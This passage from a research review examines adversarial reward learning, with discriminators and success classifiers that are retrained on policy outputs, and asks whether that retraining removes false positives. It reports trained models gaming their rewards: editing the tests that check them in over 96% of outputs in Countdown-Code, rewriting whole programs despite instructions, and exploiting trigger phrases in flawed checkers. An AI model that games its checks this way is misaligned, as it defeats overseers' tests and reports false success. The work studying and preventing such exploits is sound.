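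The critic is a language model that can score every token, and its log-odds serve as the reward. Fanconi and colleagues compared a sparse version that scores only the last token, an interval version that scores every fifteenth token and a dense version that scores every token. For each version, they first updated the critic alone 250 times, then ran 400 rounds with three critic updates for every policy update. The table shows the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on arithmetic (GSM8K), questions from many academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) and medical questions (MedReason).

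| Training method | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MedReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert reasoning | 70.1% | 48.1% | 65.4% |
| R-AIRL, sparse | 85.8% | 48.5% | 67.1% |
| R-AIRL, interval | 78.8% | 50.6% | 66.3% |
| R-AIRL, dense | 38.4% | 43.8% | 67.6% |
| Reward from a verifier | 89.0% | 53.5% | 69.2% |

Across three models and three datasets, the sparse version of R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of nine comparisons, but the verifier's reward beat every version in all nine. On these datasets, checking whether an attempt agrees with the expert's answer is almost the same as verifying it, so the information used to label the critic's training data could have served as the reward directly and would probably have worked better.

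The critic is more useful when no expert answer is available. Choosing the attempt it scored highest out of 16 at each question beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings. It could also locate errors. When the researchers inserted a mistake into correct reasoning, the largest drop in the critic's score was within seven tokens of the mistake in up to 86.1% of cases, about 30 percentage points above chance.

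The dense version scored 38.4% on GSM8K, far below fine-tuning, even though its critic kept training throughout. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to token-level scoring, which turns each of the critic's small errors into a reward. They also observed runs in which the learned reward rose, or the critic's accuracy fell towards 50%, without a lasting improvement in correct answers. In an ordinary adversarial setup, either change would be a sign that the model was approaching the expert.

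R-AIRL keeps a replay buffer of the 50 most recent batches. In their ablations, Fanconi and colleagues varied the labels, the number of attempts per question and the limits on the reward, but not the buffer or the retraining, so the results don't show whether a frozen critic with the better labels would have done as well.

### A discriminator behind a verifier

A verifier usually checks only correctness. A model fixing a bug, for example, may pass the tests after rewriting the whole file or changing the tests themselves. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) combines a verifier with a discriminator in a method called VARL. An output that fails the verifier gets a reward of 0, and one that passes gets D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human (or another demonstrator) wrote it.

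The expected reward is therefore the share of outputs that pass, multiplied by the average D among those that do. Damani and colleagues use D instead of the log-odds because log-odds can be negative. A correct output with D = 0.3 would have log-odds of −0.85, which is lower than the reward of 0 for failing the verifier. With D, an output that passes never gets a lower reward than one that fails. If the discriminator can't distinguish the model's correct outputs from the demonstrations, each correct output still gets a reward of about 0.5.

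The discriminator's negative examples are only the model outputs that pass the verifier. Failed outputs are excluded because the discriminator's score for them never affects the reward, and because a batch full of obvious failures would let it separate expert answers from model answers by correctness. If the verifier is reliable, every negative is therefore a correct answer. Labelling correct answers as negatives would be a serious error in a success classifier, but here the verifier checks success and the discriminator measures only whether the output resembles the demonstrations.

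To limit cycling and forgetting, half of the negatives come from a buffer of recent passing outputs and half from a reservoir buffer, which holds an approximately uniform random sample of all passing outputs so far. Once the reservoir is full with k outputs, the nth passing output enters with probability k/n and replaces a randomly chosen one. If an exploit produced all the passing outputs in 5 of the first 100 updates, it would make up about 5% of the reservoir after update 100, or 2.5% of the negatives, even if the recent buffer no longer contained it. Its share would then shrink gradually as training continued.

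Damani and colleagues also pause the discriminator's updates whenever its accuracy on the latest batch reaches 80%. They acknowledge that these measures reduced instability but did not eliminate it.

The bug-fixing task had 22,000 training examples with human fixes. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on the verifier alone did. The VARL model's edits were about as small as the human ones, whereas the verifier-only model tended to rewrite programs from scratch despite instructions not to.

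For story writing, the verifier was a language model that compared each story with a human one. VARL raised the win rate from 2% to 22%, as judged by a different model. Stories from a model trained on the verifier alone won slightly more often, but more than half of them had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories.

The discriminator for stories received short descriptions of plot, character and style instead of the full text. When Damani and colleagues gave it the full stories, it relied heavily on length. The length of the model's stories then fluctuated during training, and the verifier's reward was lower.

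The third task, Countdown-Code, measures exploitation directly. The model gets an arithmetic puzzle and returns two files, its solution and the test that checks it, so it can cheat by editing the test. Damani and colleagues also ran every solution against the original test, which let them count exactly how often the model cheated.

When trained with the verifier alone, the model stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the test instead. It cheated in more than 96% of its outputs, even with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned starting model. That penalty is applied token by token, and a cheating output can share most of its tokens with an honest one. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, and the model cheated in about 1% of its outputs.

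Cheating did appear under VARL at around the 30th update, then fell back almost to zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once it became common, the discriminator recognised it as typical of the model and lowered its reward. The optimal-discriminator formula gives the same account, but with a complication. The demonstrations came from another language model, and 10% of them also cheated. If a discriminator could distinguish only cheating from honest outputs, its optimal scores would be:

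| Share of the model's passing outputs that cheat | Score of a cheating output | Score of an honest output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Such a discriminator would discourage cheating only when the model cheated more often than the demonstrator, and would encourage it when the model's rate was below the demonstrator's 10%. The observed rate of 1% is lower than this theory predicts, so the real discriminator's scores must have differed from the optimal ones. But the formula shows that the protection depends on honest demonstrations, since nothing in the discriminator's training identifies cheating as wrong.

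Multiplying the verifier's reward by D was essential on this task. If the two were added, a detected cheat with D = 0.05 would earn 1.05, more than any honest attempt that failed, whereas multiplying them gives it 0.05. On bug fixing, where an answer can be both a small edit and correct, adding the rewards worked about as well.

Damani and colleagues also trained models on the discriminator's reward without the verifier. These models made small, human-like edits and rarely cheated, but their accuracy barely improved. The discriminator had learned what a human bug fix looks like, but not how to tell whether a fix works. Training against RARO's critic did improve accuracy without a verifier, but that critic wrote out its reasoning and was given the expert's answer to the same question alongside the model's.

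The published comparisons for VARL vary the discriminator's input, how the two rewards are combined, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but none freezes the discriminator or removes the buffers. The temporary rise in cheating is consistent with the discriminator adapting to a new exploit, but a discriminator trained in advance with correct labels for the 10% of demonstrations that cheated might have prevented the rise.

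## Whether retraining removes false positives or only chases them

Supporters of the retraining loop expect it to remove false positives, because the states the policy exploits are added to the negatives each time. Sceptics expect the policy to find another false positive as soon as retraining corrects the last one. The two views partly concern different outcomes. The policy may stop exploiting the classifier during training even though the finished classifier still has many errors in states that policy doesn't reach. Those errors matter if someone later uses the classifier to train or judge another policy.

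The argument for removal has six premises:

1. The policy visits the false positives that matter.
2. The states it visits become negatives.
3. Retraining lowers their scores.
4. The correction lasts.
5. Retraining creates no new false positives within the policy's reach.
6. Real successes keep a higher score than false positives.

In VICE, visited states become negatives by design. The other five premises can all fail.

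### Which false positives a policy visits

A false positive that a policy never visits can't harm that policy, but it is hard to predict which ones the policy will visit. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that a policy exploits a fixed checker's false positive only if it can reach the trigger and gains enough by doing so. Their main evidence is experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which an arithmetic checker accepted any answer containing a chosen word or phrase.

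Those experiments support the point about reach. One small instruction-tuned model was trained with the same checker flaw that had ruined the other models' accuracy. It never wrote the word "python" during training, and it learned about as well as it did with a sound checker.

Reach is also a matter of degree. Egashira and colleagues trained 51 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. For each phrase they measured the conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse than average the answers containing the phrase are, judged by the true reward. They describe four of the phrases in detail:

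| Trigger phrase | Answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

The top two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but only "Reason step by" destroyed the model's accuracy. It was common enough for training to reinforce it, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about half as common and had no effect, because the model learned to answer correctly without it.

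The evidence on how much the policy must gain is less clear. When the checker accepted the trigger "python" only half the time, no model exploited it. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low, but conditional advantage depends on the true reward, not on how often the checker accepts the trigger. The checker's reward doesn't fully explain the result either. The models started with about 20% of their answers correct, so at that point a trigger that worked half the time still earned more reward than an honest attempt.

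The order in which the model learns the two behaviours would explain this. If honest accuracy rises above 50% while the trigger is still rare, using the trigger stops being an advantage before the model has learned to do it. Egashira and colleagues didn't test this, but one of their other runs is consistent with it. With a trigger that worked 80% of the time, one model's accuracy began to collapse, then partly recovered after about 100 steps.

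This supports the case for removal, because retraining may only have to lower a false positive's score until honest behaviour scores higher, rather than push it to zero. The same experiments show why a good result with one policy is weak evidence about the next. The "python" flaw was harmless to one model and disastrous for others, and a classifier corrected with one policy's negatives has been tested only on states that policy visited.

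### One goal and three fakes

Suppose a robot can finish an attempt in the goal state or in one of three fakes, A, B and C. The classifier initially scores the goal at 0.6 and A, B and C at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. In each round, the policy goes to the state with the highest score, and retraining then gives every visited state its optimal score.

In the most favourable case, each state has a separate score, all old negatives stay in the training set, and each batch contains equal numbers of success examples and negatives. States the policy hasn't visited then keep their initial scores, except the goal, which appears in every success example.

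| Round | State the policy visits | Goal's score after retraining | Fakes not yet corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.00 | B, C |
| 2 | Goal | 0.67 | B, C |
| 3 | B | 0.75 | C |
| 4 | Goal | 0.67 | C |
| 5 | C | 0.71 | None |
| 6 | Goal | 0.67 | None |

The policy reaches the goal in round 2 but leaves it twice to chase false positives that score higher, because its own visits lower the goal's score. Each false positive's score drops to 0 after one visit, so the policy runs out of them and stays at the goal from round 6 onwards. The goal's score then drifts down towards 0.5 but never falls below it.

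This policy would never go to a fourth fake with an initial score of 0.4, so that score would stay at 0.4. The error is harmless until someone uses the classifier to train a robot that can't reach the goal. The fourth fake would then be the highest-scoring state the robot could reach.

Now suppose the classifier trains only on the latest negatives, and a false positive returns to its old score once the policy leaves it. The policy visits A, which raises the goal's score to 1, then visits the goal, which lowers that score to 0.5. By then A is back at 0.9, so the policy returns to A and keeps alternating between A and the goal forever. If the classifier also learns too slowly to raise the goal's score above 0.6, the policy alternates between A and B and never reaches the goal.

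Keeping old negatives doesn't help if a false positive looks identical to the goal. Suppose the goal is a mug on a coaster, and the camera looks straight down. A mug held just above the coaster produces the same image, so the classifier always gives both states the same score, and no amount of retraining can separate them. The policy will favor whichever state is easier to reach. If attempts last 100 steps and the robot can get the mug above the coaster in 10 steps but needs 30 to place it, holding it there earns the same reward per step for 90 steps instead of 70.

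When a task has many kinds of success, even real successes can score low. If one arrangement makes up 10% of the success examples and 60% of the policy's states, its optimal score is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6) = 0.14. With a single goal state the score can't fall below 0.5, but with k equally common arrangements the floor is 1/(k + 1), or 0.09 for ten. A policy that can reach the other arrangements will switch to them because they score higher. Otherwise, it will try every fake that scores above its own successes, so retraining has to correct fakes that it could have ignored if there had been only one goal state.

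### Corrections in a real network

A neural network doesn't store a separate score for each state, so correcting one false positive can also lower the scores of similar ones. Otherwise, a policy with a camera might find millions of slightly different false positives, each needing its own correction. For the same reason, though, an update can raise the score of a state that nobody was checking.

The classifier also has to learn fast enough. Fanconi and colleagues warn that updating the discriminator only once per policy update leaves it undertrained, so the policy can exploit the reward. *On-Policy Adversarial Flow Distillation for Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026), which trains a video generator against a discriminator, found that the generator exploited the discriminator when the discriminator's learning rate was too low. When the rate was too high, the discriminator scored nearly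 everything close to 0 and the generator learned little.

Safeguards that slow changes to a classifier also slow its corrections. *EvoHIL* moves its working classifier a tenth of the way towards the new one at each accepted update. Even if the new classifier scores a fake correctly from the start, the correction takes seven accepted updates to pass the halfway point, and the policy can keep exploiting the fake in the meantime.

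Keeping old negatives seems to make corrections last longer. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains language models against a discriminator, and keeping old negatives gave slightly higher discriminator accuracy and fewer drops below chance over 748 updates. The accuracy figures come from one run, and the language model was changing at the same time, so they don't isolate the effect on the discriminator.

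The best evidence on new false positives comes from a language-model judge that researchers fine-tuned on strings known to fool it, with the correct labels. Gupta and Joshi report that in later training, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42 over ten runs, and the fine-tuned judge prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge on two datasets. But when the researchers searched for new strings, they found some that fooled the fine-tuned judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

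The policies in this experiment stopped exploiting the judge, but the judge still had false positives. The new search doesn't show whether fine-tuning created those errors or left them in place. It also doesn't show that a policy would have found them, since the researchers were searching deliberately. They also corrected the judge only once, whereas the retraining loop would continue if a policy started using one of the new strings.

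Continued retraining can also undo progress. Diwan and colleagues used a discriminator to train a simulated humanoid to walk in a particular style. The policy eventually learned the task, but its performance fluctuated throughout and had visibly degraded at 16 million samples. They attribute such fluctuations to the reward, which keeps changing as the policy changes.

### Training a new policy on the finished classifier

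The most direct test of a finished classifier is to freeze it and use it to train a new policy from scratch. The new policy starts with clumsy behaviour that the old one had stopped producing, and may explore in a different direction. Neither difference should matter if the classifier is correct.

*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) ran this test on simulated walking robots. It trained a GAIL-style discriminator together with a policy, using 100 expert demonstrations, then trained a new policy on the final discriminator in the same environment. On the four-legged Ant, the new policy ended with a negative true score. On the Hopper, Walker and Humanoid robots, it stopped improving before reaching the expert's level.

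Their explanation is that modern methods update the policy only a little between discriminator updates. Older inverse reinforcement learning algorithms trained a policy to completion on every new version of the reward, so each version had to stay reliable for a full training run. A modern discriminator only has to stay reliable for the small policy change before its next update, and the policy is already close to the expert.

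Sapora and colleagues tried several remedies and measured how well the final reward correlated with the true one on the states the policies visited. One remedy was to keep every past trajectory as a negative. Another was to occasionally restart the policy from scratch, so that the discriminator continued to train on states from inexperienced policies. They also trained five policies at once, each with its own discriminator that used that policy's states as negatives, and averaged the discriminators' scores. The table compares training with one policy and with five.

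| Training procedure | Correlation when training one policy | Correlation when training five policies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| All past negatives kept | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Policy restarts | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Full method | 0.41 | 0.67 |

After ordinary training, the final reward had almost no correlation with the true reward. Keeping old negatives helped, but restarting the policy helped more, perhaps because old negatives come from a single path through the possible behaviours. A restarted policy can take another path and expose errors that the first one missed. A larger reward network made the correlation worse, so the original network wasn't simply too small. New policies trained on the improved rewards did much better, although they learned slowly on some robots.

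Tests of the discriminator itself support a similar conclusion. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) saved a GAIL discriminator every five rounds and tested each version on behaviour of varying quality from a separate policy trained on the true reward. Early versions identified poor behaviour fairly well, but the converged version gave it a higher reward than good behaviour. The theory would predict this for a discriminator that has lost what it learned from early negatives and is now trained against a skilled policy.

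Some researchers therefore avoid the final version of the reward model. *Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2020) reuses one from an earlier round because the last one may have overfitted. But an earlier version hasn't yet learned from the exploits that a more skilled policy would find.

A new policy can also fail without exploiting anything. *BC-IRL* (2023) trained new policies on finished rewards in a navigation task, with starting positions that differed from those in the demonstrations. The policy trained on AIRL's reward finished at a squared distance of 0.53 from the goal, compared with 0.04 for the paper's own method. After three times as many steps (15 million), the AIRL policy reached 0.08. The reward was highest in the right place but gave little guidance on the way there. If the policy had been exploiting a false positive,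 extra training would probably not have brought it to the goal.

The frozen Atari reward models mentioned earlier did fail because policies exploited them. In the example in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), the frozen model was the fully trained one from the researchers' best run. The result shows that a fully trained reward model can still be exploitable, but it doesn't test the retraining loop, because this model had not learned from policy states labeled as negatives without checking.

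McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) call such cases relearning failures in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They studied rewards learned from human preferences and found that how severe the failures are can depend on the reward model's design and the mix of behaviour in its training data. They argue that researchers should routinely test a learned reward by training new policies on it, because a policy trained alongside the reward can do well even when the reward is wrong.

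According to *FMP* (2026), methods in computer animation and humanoid control that use a discriminator to reward natural movement have to retrain it for every new policy, with access to the full set of recorded motions. Newer methods instead train a generative model on the recordings in advance and freeze it. In *SMP*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one on 100 styles of movement and derived a fixed reward for each style, which they reused across tasks. These rewards are easier to reuse because they don't depend on a particular policy's negatives, though a policy could still exploit errors in the frozen model.

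### Reward transfer in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The strongest evidence that a discriminator can be reused comes from AIRL's state-only reward. In the disabled-ant test described earlier, Fu, Luo and Levine found that a new policy trained on this reward learned to crawl forwards, whereas the other methods made no progress.

In another test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The way round a wall was on the left during the original training but on the right for the new policy. Only the version of AIRL whose reward depended on state alone consistently led the new policy to the goal. When the reward could also depend on actions, it encouraged the old, now-blocked route. That reward was good enough for imitation in the original maze, but it reflected how the expert moved as well as where the expert wanted to go.

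Limiting the reward to the state lowered the score on a simulated running robot from 1,840 to 892. A success classifier that takes only camera images has the same restriction, but this matters less because success usually depends on the state.

Later results are mixed. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) both present rewards that can train new policies under changed conditions. But *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that transfer remains poor when AIRL uses soft actor-critic to learn the reward, even though the policy imitates the expert well. Off-policy VICE also uses soft actor-critic, so its reward might be poor even when its policy performs well.

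Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the fault lies with the learning algorithm, not with AIRL. They derive a condition under which AIRL's reward should transfer, and show that large random environments almost always satisfy it. They recommend learning the reward with an on-policy algorithm, which uses only fresh experience, and then training the new policy with soft actor-critic.

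The analysis assumes that the recovered reward already produces an optimal policy in the original environment. It also treats the environment as a random table of transitions in which any state can lead to any other, whereas a robot arm moves only to nearby positions. Neither assumption has much bearing on how a network scores images it has never seen.

None of these transfer tests used success examples or camera images. Their tasks mainly involved position and movement, which are hard to fake when the reward function receives the robot's coordinates. Distinguishing a mug on a coaster from one held just above it is a harder test. None of the studies described here froze a classifier at the end of a VICE run and used it to train a new policy.

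### The best case for each view

Those who think retraining removes false positives can point out that a policy needs the classifier to be right only in the states it can reach. In the language-model experiment where a student exploited a frozen discriminator, retraining the discriminator kept answer length stable. When the models trained by Damani and colleagues began to cheat, the cheating faded within the same run. The corrected judge still made errors but prevented every collapse. Supporters can also argue that the finished classifiers were poor because their data was narrow, since a method that combined old negatives, policy restarts and several policies raised the correlation with the true reward from −0.02 to 0.67.

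Sceptics can reply that these experiments mostly track exploits the researchers already knew about. Stable answer length shows that the model isn't exploiting length, but it may be exploiting something else. This objection is weaker for Damani and colleagues, who also measured true accuracy. When the retraining loop had no replay buffer, Cai and colleagues saw their model cycle through the same set of strategies, a clear case of retraining only chasing false positives.

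Short runs can be misleading too. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model earned reward for its own confidence. The model exploited a frozen measure of confidence after about 100 steps, while a measure that changed with the model held up for the full 150 steps. In longer runs by other researchers, the changing measure collapsed as well. Unlike a success classifier, that measure didn't learn from negatives, but the example shows how a short run can miss a failure that has only been delayed.

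Much of the dispute depends on how many distinct false positives a policy can reach. Retraining soon removes them all if there are only three, as in the example above, but it may never do so if an exploring robot can keep finding new ones. Researchers could measure this by counting the new kinds of false positive in each round. A falling count would support the view that retraining removes false positives, while a steady count would support the view that it only chases them. But policy negatives can't provide that count, because the loop labels both real successes and false positives as negative.

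### What independent labels add

A policy negative records only that the policy reached a state, whereas an independent label records whether the task was done, regardless of what produced the state. Independent labels can come from a person, a program that tests the result, or another sensor.

With enough correctly labelled examples, the classifier's optimal score is the probability that a state is a success. A successful arrangement that makes up 60% of the policy's states would then score 1 instead of 0.14, and its score wouldn't fall as the robot improved. Checked labels also stay correct when the policy changes, so they can accumulate in one dataset for training later classifiers.

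A second sensor can detect even a false positive that looks identical to the goal. A scale under the coaster, for example, would distinguish a mug resting on it from one held above it. The reward can use the scale's reading directly, or the classifier can receive it as another input. Using the reading only to label images wouldn't work, because the classifier can't learn a difference that isn't in the image.

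A few labels may be enough if they are well chosen. In one study described by Gupta and Joshi, true labels for 20% of the problems kept a language model's training from collapsing when the researchers selected those problems deliberately, but not when they selected them at random. For a success classifier, the states to check are those it scores highest, which are the ones Singh and colleagues asked their users about.

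How the labels enter training also matters. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their flawed checker and a correct one. Using the correct checker every tenth step was enough to rescue models that would otherwise have stopped improving early. With the "python" trigger, they needed it every second step to prevent collapse. In most cases the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct answers, so the flawed checker accepted everything. The correct labels fixed the policy's behaviour, but the checker was not retrained on them and remained as wrong as before.

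Retraining on correct labels isn't a complete solution either. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained a reward model directly on true rewards in a simple grid game. The model's predictions closely matched the true reward in that game, but it had learned a different rule. In a changed version of the game, that rule would have sent an agent to an object that destroyed the goal. Correct labels fix the model's predictions for the states they cover, but a new policy can still reach other states.

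Independent labels are therefore also useful as a test. A person could check 50 of the highest-scoring states from the latest policy. If all 50 are real successes, the false-positive rate among such states is probably below about 6%. This estimate applies only to that policy, so the person would need to repeat the check as training continues and with a new policy trained on the frozen classifier.
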